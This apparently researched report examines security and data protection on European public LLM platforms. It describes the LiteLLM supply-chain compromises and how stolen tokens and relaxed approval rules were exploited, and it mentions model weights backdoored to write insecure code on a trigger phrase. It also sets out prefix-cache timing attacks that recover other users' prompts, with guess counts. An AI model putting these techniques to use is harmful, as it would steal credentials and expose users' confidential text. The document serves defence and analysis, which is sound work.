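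On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to enter the tool. The agents needed access to GitHub to propose code changes, and the team had given them a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. A token with narrower rights would have been enough. The attacker copied the token, which GitHub accepted without a second factor, and used it to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.

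LiteLLM normally requires a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish bug fixes more often, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker pointed the pipeline at a malicious copy of the code, started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. Restoring the rule alone would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule again.

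Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM's team noticed it shortly before 13:00, and it was no longer available by 13:23. The malicious container images, which package the gateway with everything it needs to run, stayed online until 14:20 because the team had to wake the people with access to them. The labels "latest" and "main-stable" also pointed to malicious images, so operators could receive one without requesting the new version by number, according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026).

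The October code took much the same credentials as the March code, along with passwords saved in browsers and tokens for AI tools. It also took the model providers' keys from the gateway's database, and sent everything to a web address that resembled the project's. Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that a second component contacted a server every hour for new code to run.

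Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could reach, a typical first step in LLMjacking. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

These accounts also do not name any European research platform as a victim of either release. The European organisations TechRadar lists in connection with the March attack are companies such as Thales, Deutsche Bahn and Munich Re. Using LiteLLM is not evidence that AI4EOSC or FedLLM installed a malicious version, and many operators did not update on those two days. Both platforms could settle this for their users by publishing which versions they were running at the time.

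### Which defences would have worked

An operator can fix the exact version of every package it installs and record a *hash* for each, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The installer then rejects any file that doesn't match. In March, fixed versions could have kept the malicious Trivy out of LiteLLM's pipeline and the malicious LiteLLM off operators' servers. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched whatever version was newest. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because its developers had fixed the versions inside it, according to a company notice reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026).

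In October the official images were malicious, so operators also had to pin the image by its hash. The list of pinned versions should include packages that come with other software. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* names several tools that depend on LiteLLM, including MLflow, which AI4EOSC uses to record experiments.

However, a hash only proves that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded. An operator who chose to upgrade on the afternoon of 21 October would have recorded the hash of the malicious file. The digital signature also looked correct, because LiteLLM's real pipeline had built and signed the release. Comparing the package with the public source code would have exposed it, since Singh found an extra line of build instructions that is not in LiteLLM's repository. Few publicly funded teams have time to do this for every update.

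If the master key had expired after 90 days, it would have been useless by late August, which would have stopped the October attack at its first step. After March, LiteLLM replaced its permanent PyPI token with short-lived ones, which a thief has to use almost immediately. This did not prevent the October attack, because the attacker controlled the pipeline and used it to publish the release in the normal way. Expiry would have done little to stop the attackers at the Commission, who used their key on the day they stole it and promptly created another. They would have been slowed down more if the stolen key had not had permission to create new ones.

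Each AI4EOSC site could give the central gateway a different key that has a quota and can only send prompts. An intruder in the central gateway then could not change the settings of the sites' own gateways, and any site could block the intruder without waiting for the others. The intruder could still read the prompts that pass through the central gateway. Separate keys are also less useful if all the sites install the same malicious gateway release on the same day, which is a reason to update them at different times.

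A firewall that restricts outgoing traffic could have stopped the October code from sending out what it had collected. A gateway for open-weight models needs to reach the participating sites, the login service and its own database, but not unfamiliar web addresses. The firewall should also block ordinary programs from the internal address where cloud providers issue credentials to servers, because the malicious code requested those credentials too. Restricting traffic is less effective on build machines, which usually need access to GitHub, because CERT-EU reports that TeamPCP's tools could send stolen secrets out through GitHub repositories.

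Researchers need to send prompts to a gateway from anywhere, but only the operator's staff need to change its settings. If the administration pages and the matching commands are reachable only from an internal network, a stranger cannot use a default master key to install a guardrail, and an ordinary user cannot reach the settings even if LiteLLM fails to check permissions. The operator has to test this with a real low-privilege account, because the Check Point flaw was a difference between the permissions users were meant to have and those the software enforced. Restricting administration to an internal network would not have closed the MCP flaw on a platform that offers tools to outside users, since they need to reach that part of the gateway.

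### Waiting for updates and patching quickly

Waiting a few days before installing new versions would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases, because each was on PyPI for less than three hours. PyPI recommends a "cooldown" of, for example, three days, and its installer can enforce this.

The method relies on other people finding the problem during the wait. In March, PyPI received 13 reports from users, many of whom presumably had the malicious version on their machines. If everyone waited three days, PyPI would have to rely more on security researchers who scan new packages without installing them. A less noticeable attack could also go undetected for longer than three days, and the March code might have done so if a bug in it had not crashed victims' machines.

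Delaying an update is dangerous when it fixes a flaw that attackers already know about. Attackers needed only a made-up token and a gateway reachable from the internet to exploit the MCP flaw, so a vulnerable gateway stayed exposed until its operator installed the fix. PyPI therefore advises operators to combine the cooldown with a scanner for known vulnerabilities, and notes that two widely used update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security fixes by default. Skipping it brings back some of the risk that the cooldown reduces, because security fixes come through the same pipeline as other releases. Developers also face pressure to move quickly, which led LiteLLM to relax its approval rule.

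A public platform could reasonably wait several days before installing new features and decide case by case how quickly to install security fixes. If a flaw is serious and strangers can reach it, the operator can first block the affected part of the gateway, then test the fix at one site before the others install it. Blocking the MCP endpoint, for example, would interrupt tools but leave ordinary chat running. If the flaw affects only a feature that the platform has switched off, waiting adds little risk. Somebody has to make these decisions at short notice, including at weekends, which a project with two or three engineers may struggle to manage.

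### Checking model files

Operators also download models from public sites such as Hugging Face. Some older model files use Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. A malicious pickle file can steal credentials just as a malicious package can. The newer safetensors format stores only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so operators can avoid this risk by using it and refusing pickle files. Some models also come with their own Python code, which the serving engine vLLM runs only if the operator allows it.

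Other precautions resemble those for packages. The operator can download the model from the developer's own account rather than a stranger's copy, record the hash of each file and keep an approved copy on an internal server. The GPU machines then load that copy and need no internet access. But a matching hash does not show that a model is harmless. Somebody may have trained it to write insecure code when a particular phrase appears in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. Scanners that look for malicious instructions in a file cannot find this behaviour, because it is stored in the model's weights.

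AI4EOSC automatically processes the AI modules in its marketplace, which are packaged models that users can contribute. Heredia and colleagues report that this process includes security scans and records where each module came from and how its authors built it. Each site deploys its own large language models separately, using vLLM. It is not publicly clear how the sites check the model files or whether they all follow the same rules.

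## Keeping users apart on shared computers

Supercomputing centres own the GPUs that large models need, but they built their systems for jobs that can wait. A physicist submits a simulation, waits hours or days for free processors and collects the results later, while a chatbot user expects the answer to start within seconds. An operator that puts a language model on a supercomputer has to respond that quickly without opening the machine to the internet. It also has to keep users apart even though their requests run inside the same program.

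### Why supercomputers make poor web servers

Most centres share out their machines with a *batch scheduler*, often a program called Slurm. Users specify how many processors a job needs and for how long, and Slurm starts the job only when all of them are free. This suits a calculation with a beginning and an end better than a web service, which runs indefinitely and needs more machines at noon than at midnight. Starting a model only when somebody asks for it would not help much, because a large one can take ten minutes to load into GPU memory. *Chat AI* (Doosthosseini, Decker and colleagues, 2024) reports this loading time from the Göttingen computing centre GWDG.

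Network restrictions are another obstacle to running a chat service. The GPU machines usually have no direct internet access. Researchers connect to a separate login machine through SSH, an encrypted protocol for controlling a remote computer, and have no administrator rights there. These restrictions protect research data, and they protect the hardware from criminals who want to use it to mine cryptocurrency. A chat service needs a public website, and a flaw in that website could let an outsider into the system.

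On a supercomputer, each researcher normally has an account, and the operating system stops one account from reading another's files. Most people who use a chat service have no such account, so the service runs all its models under a single shared one. The operating system and Slurm therefore cannot distinguish one person's requests from another's, and the service itself must identify people and keep their data separate.

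### How SAIA connects a website to a supercomputer

GWDG's solution is SAIA, the software behind its Chat AI service. Chat AI opened in February 2024 and had about 9,000 registered users by June. GWDG also developed a Kubernetes-based alternative but chose SAIA to run its language models, according to *Interactive and Urgent HPC* (2026).

SAIA runs the login page, the gateway and the chat interface on an ordinary web server outside the supercomputer. A program on that server, the HPC proxy, keeps an SSH connection open to the supercomputer's login machine and sends every request through it. A script there looks up which GPU machine is running the requested model and forwards the request to that machine.

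Every five seconds the proxy sends a signal that keeps the connection alive and starts SAIA's own scheduler. This scheduler checks Slurm for running models and submits jobs for any that are on its list of models that should be running but are missing. It also tracks the average number of simultaneous requests for each model, starting more copies when the average is high and letting surplus jobs expire when it is low. Slurm handles these as normal jobs, so the models can run beside the simulations and the centre does not have to replace its scheduling system.

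The web server must store an SSH key to open the connection. A thief could normally use such a key to run any command that the account allows. SAIA prevents this with an SSH setting called ForceCommand, which makes the login machine run only the forwarding script when this key is used, whatever command is requested. SAIA's installation instructions, reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, also switch off port forwarding for this key, which a thief might otherwise use to reach other machines inside the centre.

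### What an intruder could still do

Doosthosseini and colleagues analyze several attacks on their own system. In one, an intruder takes control of the container that runs the web interface. The intruder could then read messages as users type them and alter the traffic until somebody notices. Old conversations would be safe because they are stored only in users' browsers. To reach the rest of the web server, the intruder would have to break out of the container and obtain administrator rights.

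An intruder who got that far might find the SSH key, but could use it only to call the forwarding script, which would presumably still let them send prompts to the models at GWDG's expense. To get further, they would need a flaw in the script, such as a way to disguise a shell command as a request. The developers therefore made the script accept only a fixed set of request paths and avoided functions that execute text as code.

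This is a sound design for protecting the supercomputer, which the developers considered the most important goal. It protects users less well, because messages travel unencrypted inside the system, and someone who controls the web server can read all current traffic without touching the supercomputer. Doosthosseini and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that users' own software could encrypt each message so that only the supercomputer can decrypt it. They also built the system themselves and argue for its security, which is weaker evidence than an attempted break-in by outsiders.

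The extra security adds little delay. In 50 measurements on a system that was not overloaded, the first token of an answer arrived after an average of 51 milliseconds. The SSH step accounted for 10.5 milliseconds of that, and the developers put the delay from the whole architecture at about 23 milliseconds, too short for most users to notice. The models also reach their capacity long before the SSH connection does. The connection can carry about 200 requests a second, but in the same tests one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model could complete only about two short answers a second.

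Reliability suffers more. If the SSH connection breaks, the whole service stops, although the proxy now reconnects automatically. When several machines failed at a busy time, Slurm sometimes had no free GPUs for a replacement, so the model became unavailable.

### How users share a GPU

SAIA separates the website from the supercomputer, but it does not separate users from each other once their requests reach a model. Their requests all go to the same serving engine, in this case vLLM.

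Giving each group its own copy of a model would be safer, but few centres could afford it. Doosthosseini and colleagues needed two H100 GPUs, among the most powerful available in 2024, to run one copy of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Their test system had 40 such GPUs, enough for 20 copies if the centre ran nothing else. Users therefore share copies, and the engine processes many requests together in short steps, each of which can include text from several users. The engine uses its own records to match each piece of text to the right user.

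Before a model answers, it processes the prompt and calculates numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses again for every later token. They can take up about a megabyte per token. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the text before it, so two prompts with the same first page produce the same numbers for that page. A prefix cache stores these numbers and reuses them. If the first word of two prompts differs, nothing can be reused, even if all the later text matches.

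vLLM stores the cache in blocks, by default of 16 tokens each. It gives every block a hash that it computes from the block's text and the hash of the block before. When a new prompt arrives, the engine compares hashes from the beginning and reuses blocks until it reaches one that differs.

The saving is large for long prompts. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured it with a small model and a 2,119-token text on an A100, an older GPU. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the engine had to process the text and 32.8 milliseconds when the text was already cached. If ten members of the sociologist's team send different transcripts after the same long coding instructions, the engine has to process the instructions only once.

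### How a fast reply gives away a prompt

The same saving makes the timing leak possible. A stranger with an ordinary account can send a prompt that begins with a guess at the sociologist's text and time the reply, without access to the sociologist's account or the GPU's memory.

An attacker cannot feasibly guess a whole page of unknown text this way. But research prompts often follow a template, which a colleague or former assistant may know. Suppose the template has four blanks, for an interviewee's occupation, town, age and employer, and the attacker has a list of 100 candidates for each. If the attacker can confirm the blanks one at a time, it takes at most 100 guesses for each, or 400 in total. If the attacker can only confirm all four together, it can take up to 100 million guesses (100 × 100 × 100 × 100).

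Which of these applies depends partly on how the cache is divided into blocks. The engine reuses a block only if all of it matches, so the attacker has to guess blanks in the same block together.

| Position of the four blanks | Most guesses needed |
|---|---|
| Each in a different block | 4 × 100 = 400 |
| Two in each of two blocks | 2 × 100² = 20,000 |
| All in one block | 100⁴ = 100,000,000 |

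Larger blocks make free text much harder to recover. Addagada calculates that with vLLM's default block size, an attacker who knows nothing about the next 16 tokens faces about 10⁸³ possibilities. But larger blocks don't protect against an attacker who only wants to check a single suspicion. A local official who knows the template and wonders whether a particular employee gave an interview may be able to find out with one request containing that person's details.

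### Measured attacks

In *I Know What You Asked*, presented at the security conference NDSS, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a related attack on SGLang, another widely used serving engine. SGLang can give priority to waiting requests that match more of the cache. The attackers fill the queue with dummy requests, add their guesses and watch the order of the replies. SGLang answers a correct guess before the wrong ones. The attackers recover the prompt one token at a time, using their own language model to suggest likely next words.

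In one example, the attackers knew the template of a fitness prompt and recovered the user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 guesses, not counting the dummy requests. Without any prior knowledge, the attack succeeded in 95% of cases on average, counting partial recoveries. It recovered 899 of 1,000 simple instructions in full, but only 56 of 180 irregular prompts from an online marketplace. Unusual words took more guesses. For example, the token "Frank" in a question about the Frankish Kingdom took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it.

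Guessing a whole prompt took between about 1,500 and 4,800 attempts on average, depending on the type of prompt. A platform could notice that many odd requests from one account or stop them with a quota, but sixty would look like normal use over an afternoon.

The researchers ran the attack on a single GPU in a laboratory, and it would be harder on a real service. The attacker's guess has to reach the same copy of the model as the victim's prompt. SAIA picks a copy at random, so with five copies running, a guess would reach the right one only about a fifth of the time. The attacker's guesses also enter the cache, so repeating a guess to get a clearer measurement produces a fast reply whether or not the victim sent the text.

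The leak also depends on how busy the server is. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) measured response times for several models and found that the leak is clearest with large models, long shared texts and few other users. On a busy server, waiting times vary so much that they hide the timing difference. The Erlangen service, whose operators describe it as heavily overrun, may therefore leak little during the day, but an attacker could wait until the evening.

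Commercial services have had this problem too. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) tested 17 providers and detected caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache among all their customers. OpenAI now limits sharing to one organisation, and Anthropic limits it to one workspace within an organisation.

### Flaws in the serving engine

The leak in vLLM is listed in the public register of security vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-46570. After its disclosure, the developers added a setting called cache_salt. A *salt* is an extra value that goes into the hash of the first block. Each later hash depends on the one before, so two users with different salts never match each other's blocks, even if they send identical text. The setting is optional, so an operator can install every update and still share one cache among all its users.

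A flaw that let an attacker run code inside the engine would be far more serious. The engine holds the text of every request it is working on, so the attacker could read prompts directly instead of guessing them, and separate caches would not help. A closed network would limit the damage by preventing the GPU machines from sending data straight to the internet. However, the attacker might still get text out by hiding it in the model's answers. A separate engine for each group, like the reserved models at AI4EOSC, would contain such an attack much better.

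### What separate caches cost

Giving every user a separate cache closes the timing leak between them but slows the service by an amount that depends on what people send. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, ran eight copies of a model at full load and found that separating the cache by account kept 94.5% of the throughput of a fully shared cache. At that rate, an operator with 100 GPUs would lose the output of five or six of them.

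The loss can be much greater for some groups. Pennas and colleagues constructed a workload in which users sent prompts similar to one another's but never repeated their own. Separate caches did not help, because no user's prompt matched anything in their own cache. A class of students who each asked one question about the same long document would come close to this case.

Several research groups have tried to recover the speed lost by using separate caches. CacheSolidarity, built by Pennas and colleagues, lets everyone share the cache until a second user reuses a piece of text, then stops other users from matching anything beyond that point. It achieved up to 70% more reuse than separate caches and up to 30% shorter waiting times. But it cannot stop an attacker who guesses correctly on the first attempt, and it left about 4% of prompts containing private details unprotected. Pennas and colleagues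 recommend complete separation for anyone who needs absolute security.

Sun and Xiao keep the shared cache but delay any reply sped up by another user's text until it would have been ready without the speedup. The operator still saves the computing work, and the attacker sees no difference in speed. This kept 98.4% of the throughput, and attackers could do only slightly better than chance. *Mirage* (2026) describes a system that disguises response times only after it detects a pattern of probing. Both defences are newer and more complicated than a salt, so a small team would have more to maintain and could more easily make a mistake.

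A simpler compromise is to share only public text, such as the platform's standard instructions, and to add the salt where the user's own text begins. Addagada estimates from the earlier measurements that this would keep about 93% of the time saved when a prompt consists of 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones. However, vLLM's setting can currently add a salt only at the start of the prompt, so it does not yet support this approach.

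For a research platform, protecting interview transcripts seems worth a 5% loss of throughput, so separate caches for each user would be a sensible default. A project team could then choose to share one cache among its members. It is not publicly clear how AI4EOSC, FedLLM or Aitta configure their caches.

### When a gateway merges its users

The serving engine cannot identify the user who sent a request, so the gateway has to supply the salt. It should derive the salt from the user's login and a secret stored on the gateway. If users could choose their own salts, an attacker who learned another user's salt could use it too.

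On platforms with several gateways in a row, such as AI4EOSC, all users share one cache again if a site's gateway drops the salt or replaces it with a single salt for the whole central gateway. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) showed this effect with commercial models. One customer could detect another's text when the inner of two gateways overwrote the customer's identity, but not when it preserved it.

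The same researchers tested five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM, connected to OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the five gives each customer a separate key to the provider by default. The provider treats everyone using a shared key as one customer and lets them share a cache. In the OpenAI test, one user sent a long text, and a second user then sent the same text from a different account. The provider's reply to the second user reported that 1,408 tokens had come from the cache, so an attacker who reads that number does not need to measure response times.

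Sun and colleagues then recovered eight words in a row from a test account they controlled on one commercial relay service. The experiment shows that an attacker can chain guesses together, but the researchers had limited each word to four candidates, so real text would be much harder to recover.

This matters to any European operator that relays requests to a commercial provider. Withholding users' names from the provider, as GWDG does, protects their identity but can make them look like one customer. The researchers did not test GWDG's service or Microsoft's cloud, so GWDG's service may not have this problem. Giving each user a separate provider account is rarely practical; Anthropic, for example, allows an organisation at most 100 workspaces. If the provider divides its cache by user label, the gateway can instead attach a different label to each user's requests. Sun and colleagues estimate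 that adding the label after the public part of the prompt would raise costs by only 1.7 to 2.5%.

### Hiding data from the administrator

Separate caches do not protect users from the operator's administrators or from an intruder who has taken over the whole machine. Both can read prompts in memory. They could also copy the cache and reconstruct the original text from the stored keys and values.

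A trusted execution environment is meant to keep administrators from reading users' data. The processor encrypts a protected part of the main memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the administrator sees only encrypted data. For a language model, this protection must also cover the GPU. The GPU must block outside access to its own memory, and data must be encrypted as it moves between the processor and the GPU. This encryption takes time, and an operator would have to measure the slowdown with its own models and typical prompts.

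Users also need to know which program is running inside the protected area, since the operator could have put one there that copies every prompt. They can check this through *attestation*, in which the hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. The sociologist's own software compares this hash with that of the published version and sends the transcript only if they match. Attestation would be most useful in a federation such as FedLLM, where a user may know EGI but not the staff who run the GPUs in another country.

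A valid signature shows which software is running, but that software may still contain bugs. The timing leak would also work inside a trusted execution environment if users share an engine and its cache. The guarantee also depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. Somebody who extracted a key by tampering with the hardware could sign a false report for an unprotected machine, so the operator still needs a locked server room and trustworthy staff.

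The protected area must also include every program that reads the text. In SAIA, an intruder on the web server would see a message before it reached the GPU. Encrypting messages on the user's computer would prevent this, but a gateway outside the protected area could no longer check prompts for abuse. The operator would have to run its guard model inside the protected area.

Some Nvidia GPUs already support trusted execution environments. Doosthosseini and colleagues consider them an additional defence worth pursuing, but not a basic requirement for their service. These priorities are reasonable for most public platforms, because a stranger with an account can exploit a shared cache, while reading a server's memory takes an insider or a break-in. Hospitals and companies with valuable trade secrets may have more reason to worry about insiders.

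### What LUMI promises

The LUMI AI Factory, which offers Aitta, answers companies' questions about confidentiality in its *FAQ*. LUMI does not automatically encrypt stored data, but users can encrypt their own files. Encryption in transit depends on the protocol. Common protocols such as SSH and TLS, which protects web traffic, encrypt data by default.

Encrypting files protects them if somebody steals a disk or copies the storage. It cannot protect a transcript while a model processes it, because the user has to decrypt the text first. A company that encrypts its archive on LUMI and then sends documents to a shared model still relies on the serving engine to keep users apart.

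The LUMI AI Factory also uses "confidentiality" to mean how much a customer has to publish. Small and medium-sized companies can apply for free computing time in return for a brief public report. Paying customers do not have to publish anything, and neither do users of some free national programmes, such as Business Finland's. These terms protect a company's plans from competitors who read project reports, but paying for access does not in itself change which users share a GPU.

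CSC's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate does not settle that question either. A company that wants to use Aitta should ask CSC whether customers share a prefix cache, who can read prompts in memory, and whether it can have a model to itself.

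## Protecting prompts, documents and logs

A serving engine needs the sociologist's transcript only while it processes her request. Other parts of the service may keep copies much longer, whether for her convenience, for security or by accident. Deleting one copy doesn't delete the others.

### Where copies of a prompt remain

The chat history is the copy of a conversation that the user knows about. If the service stores it only in the user's browser, as Göttingen's Chat AI does, anyone who can use that computer can read it until the user clears it. A history on the operator's server, like that of AI4EOSC's chatbot, lets the user continue on another computer, but an intruder who reaches the server can read everyone's conversations. If the platform uses retrieval-augmented generation, the server may also hold a document twice, as the original file and as the passages that the software cut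 from it, and a delete button has to remove both.

AI4EOSC's API logs leave out the content of prompts, but a gateway can still save text accidentally. A program that fails on a request may write the whole request into an error report, or an engineer looking for a bug may turn on detailed logging and forget to turn it off. The operator's administrators can read these records, as can any outside company that collects error reports for them. The same can happen at the site that runs the model, where the administrators may work for another organisation in another country.

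If the gateway relays the request, the commercial provider also receives the text and, depending on the contract, may keep it temporarily to check for abuse. Backups then copy whatever the other systems hold. If an operator keeps nightly backups for 90 days, a conversation that the sociologist deletes on 1 March remains in the backups until late May.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers universities, national computing centres and companies, while Regulation 2018/1725 applies very similar rules to EU institutions. Both protect only personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. An interviewee's remarks fall under these laws wherever a copy is stored, including on a sociologist's laptop. A company's source code or an unpublished formula usually is not personal data, so its confidentiality depends mainly on contracts, terms of use and trade secret law.

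### Who answers for the data

An organisation is the controller if it decides the purpose of the processing and the essentials, such as which data to collect and how long to keep them, even if it doesn't decide every technical detail. A processor works for the controller under a written contract. The EDPS's *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), which advises EU institutions on Regulation 2018/1725, warns that the AI Act's terms "provider" and "deployer" do not correspond to these roles. Each organisation has to work out its role case by case.

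An operator that runs its own models is the controller for its accounts and logs, because it decides what to record. The sociologist's university is probably the controller for the interview transcript, because it decided to conduct the interviews, and the operator is its processor. The two therefore need a contract, which a researcher who signs up on her own and accepts the terms of use is unlikely to have arranged. According to *PANEL* (2026), a paper on survey software, a laboratory that itself hosts the software becomes the controller for the responses. It would remain responsible for them even if it sent them to a public platform for analysis.

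When a platform relays requests to a commercial provider, that provider normally becomes a further processor. If it used the prompts to train its own models, it would become a controller for that use, because it would be pursuing its own purpose. The contract therefore has to prohibit such training.

The roles depend on who actually makes the decisions, which is harder to establish in a federation. If EGI sets FedLLM's rules on logs, and Masaryk University and HUN-REN SZTAKI carry them out, EGI is the controller and the two sites are its processors. If the partners decide these things together, they are joint controllers and must agree openly on who does what. If Masaryk alone decided to change its configuration to keep prompts for 30 days to investigate attacks, it would probably become a controller for that log, even if it remained a processor for everything else.

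None of the examples in the EDPS guidance covers a federation. The closest concerns a recruitment tool that one institution develops and another buys and fills with applicants' data. The two institutions are separate controllers because the developer never sees the data. If they built the tool together and both fed data into it, they would be joint controllers for its development. Neither case fits FedLLM well, because its sites process other people's prompts.

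After a break-in, the GDPR normally gives a controller 72 hours to notify the data protection authority once it knows that personal data have leaked. That is too little time for three organisations to work out which of them is the controller. An interviewee who wants her words erased also needs a single contact, who must be able to make the other organisations delete their copies. Data processing agreements like AI4EOSC's can settle both points in advance.

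### What the law requires

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis. For EU institutions this is usually a task in the public interest, which must be laid down in EU law and can include running the institution itself. The EDPS notes that they cannot rely on "legitimate interest", a more flexible basis in the GDPR that companies often use. Public universities face a similar limit when they carry out their public tasks. Consent rarely helps, because the people named in a document are usually not there to give it, and anyone who does give it can withdraw it later. The sociologist's interviewees may have signed forms agreeing to take part in a study, but whether their consent covers the use of an outside AI service depends on what she told them. Transcripts about health, religion or political opinions need a specific exception as well as a legal basis.

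Data minimisation means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. According to the guidance, institutions should first check whether anonymised or synthetic data would be enough. The sociologist can replace names with codes on her own computer before she uploads anything, so that any later copy would do less harm if it leaked. The transcript still wouldn't be anonymous, since an interviewee's occupation, town, age and employer may be enough to identify him.

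A controller must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people, and new technology makes such a risk more likely. The controller must review the assessment when the risks change, for example when a platform adds a web search tool or a model that runs elsewhere. If reasonable measures cannot reduce a risk enough, an EU institution must consult the EDPS.

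The European Ombudsman carried out such an assessment for its GPT@EC pilot. By contrast, in *How not to deploy generative AI*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, accuses the European Parliament of skipping assessments it should have performed for its public archive chatbot. The group also reports that the Parliament's test of the chatbot consisted of thirty questions in French. The chatbot runs Anthropic's model Claude on Amazon's cloud.

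Security measures must match the risk. The EDPS wants institutions to add controls against known weaknesses of language models, such as prompt injection, and to test whether retrieval-augmented generation leaks personal data from the document collection. But its guidance prescribes no specific technical measures. Two platforms can both comply with the law while one keeps prompts for a day and the other for a year, so a claim of GDPR compliance gives users little information about how a platform handles their transcripts.

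### How GPT@EC handles its users' text

The EDPS's notice to its staff about GPT@EC, published on 20 May 2026, is one of the most detailed public accounts of a European language model service. Staff sign in through EU Login, which supplies a username and email address. A second system adds their department and type of employment to determine their access. Depending on the model they choose, their text stays on the Commission's servers or goes to Microsoft, Amazon or Mistral AI.

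The outside companies process the text only in memory, according to the EDPS. The cloud provider's own abuse monitoring, which could scan users' text, is switched off, and the Commission's scanner checks the traffic instead. Most of what remains is therefore in the Commission's data centre:

| Data | How long the Commission keeps them |
|---|---|
| Login and authorisation records | 6 months |
| Security and audit logs, including encrypted prompts and answers | 1 year |
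| Chat history | Until the user deletes it or has not logged in for over 6 months |
| Token counts and other billing records | 2 years |
| Feedback to the support team | 24 months |

Users might misunderstand the second row. The scanner checks prompts and answers as they pass through and does not keep them for that purpose, but the audit log records every interaction in full, along with the user's email address, IP address and chosen model. Deleting a conversation from the chat history therefore probably does not delete the encrypted copy in the log. Chats that a user marks as "sensitive non-classified", a Commission category for confidential material below official secrets, never enter the chat history. The notice does not mention a similar exception for the audit log, and it gives no retention period for backups.

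The EDPS adds that nobody can read the logged conversations in clear text, "not even" system administrators. There are almost certainly exceptions, because an audit log that nobody could ever decrypt would serve no purpose. The European Ombudsman lists strict management of the encryption keys and a log of every access to them, which suggests that some people can obtain a key under a set procedure. It is not publicly clear who these people are or who has to approve their access. Investigators of a security incident may also keep logs for longer than a year under separate rules.

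The Ombudsman's record, last updated in November 2025, gives a retention period of 90 days for users' interactions, which is shorter than the period in the Supervisor's notice. The Commission may have lengthened the period since then, or the two figures may refer to different stores of data. The record also restricts staff to "in-house" models, but the only model it lists is GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud. Someone who complains to the Ombudsman might reasonably take "in-house" to mean that the text of the complaint stays on EU machines.

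The two institutions also describe the roles differently. The European Ombudsman describes the Commission as a processor and Microsoft as its sub-processor. The EDPS treats the Commission as a processor when it provides the tool, but as a separate controller when it logs activity, bills for usage and scans for abuse. The EDPS's description is more convincing, because the Commission decides what to log and for how long. More such differences are likely, because every body that uses GPT@EC has to document its own use, as the EU's aviation safety agency EASA does. A research federation with looser ties should expect at least as much disagreement about roles, since these institutions disagree even though they share one service under written agreements.

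### Sending sensitive text to local models

The European Commission announced at the launch of GPT@EC that it offers models for different levels of sensitivity. With such *routing*, users can send harmless text, such as a press release, to any model, including the strongest commercial ones, but may send a confidential file only to a model on the institution's own machines.

GPT@JRC, the predecessor of GPT@EC, applied the idea strictly. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science department, opened it to its own staff in mid-2023 and later to other EU institutions. *The Proof Is in the Eating* (De Longueville, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform for more than 10,000 people that runs open-weight models on the centre's own GPUs and commercial models in European data centres. Contracts bar the commercial providers from storing or reusing the data. The platform is designed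 never to process "sensitive non-classified" text in the cloud. Chat history is off by default, and users who turn it on store it in their own browsers, so the server holds less than GPT@EC's does. De Longueville and colleagues built the system they describe, but an auditor could check these design choices.

The European Parliament has developed a similar platform, EPGenAI Hub. About 2,100 people there, roughly 20% of staff, use AI every day, and the Parliament wants them to stop pasting draft laws into public chatbots. It was testing the Hub in July 2026 and planned to introduce it from September at the earliest (Stanciuc, 2026, *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs*). Users choose a model according to how sensitive the task is. The Hub runs partly on the Parliament's own infrastructure and partly on external hosting (TechRadar, *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’*).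 Of the listed models, the Parliament could run Llama, GPT-OSS and Mistral Small itself, but ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet are hosted externally.

TechRadar also reports that Parliament employees may not enter sensitive information into any AI tool. If that rule applies to the Hub, its local models will be of limited use for confidential work. It is not publicly clear how long the Hub keeps prompts.

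Routing works only if somebody judges the sensitivity of the text correctly. Commission staff choose the model themselves, according to *European Commission launches own generative AI bot with data security in mind* (Hersey, 2024). People in a hurry misjudge, and they have a motive to treat text as harmless because the most capable model is often an external one. The sociologist, for example, might wrongly consider her transcript harmless once she has removed the names.

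A classifier could decide instead, provided that it runs locally. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 prompts a day, of which 500 are sensitive, and the classifier recognises 95% of those. The platform would still send 25 sensitive prompts outside every day. If the classifier also misjudges 5% of the harmless prompts, 475 of them would go to a weaker model unnecessarily. Classifiers find names and identity numbers more easily than unpublished chemical formulas, which may look like published ones.

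A chat interface usually sends the earlier messages again with each new one, so the model can follow the conversation. If the sociologist discusses her transcript with a local model and then switches to a commercial one to polish a paragraph, the interface may send the transcript too. The platform should therefore give the whole conversation the label of the most sensitive text in it, including any document that retrieval software adds. Gateways can also redirect requests automatically when a model is overloaded. If the backup is a cloud model, this sends confidential text outside the platform, so the gateway should return an error for sensitive requests instead.

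The safest default is to use local models unless the user chooses otherwise. Platforms that run only open-weight models, such as AI4EOSC, avoid most of these problems but do not offer the strongest commercial models.

### European servers and foreign governments

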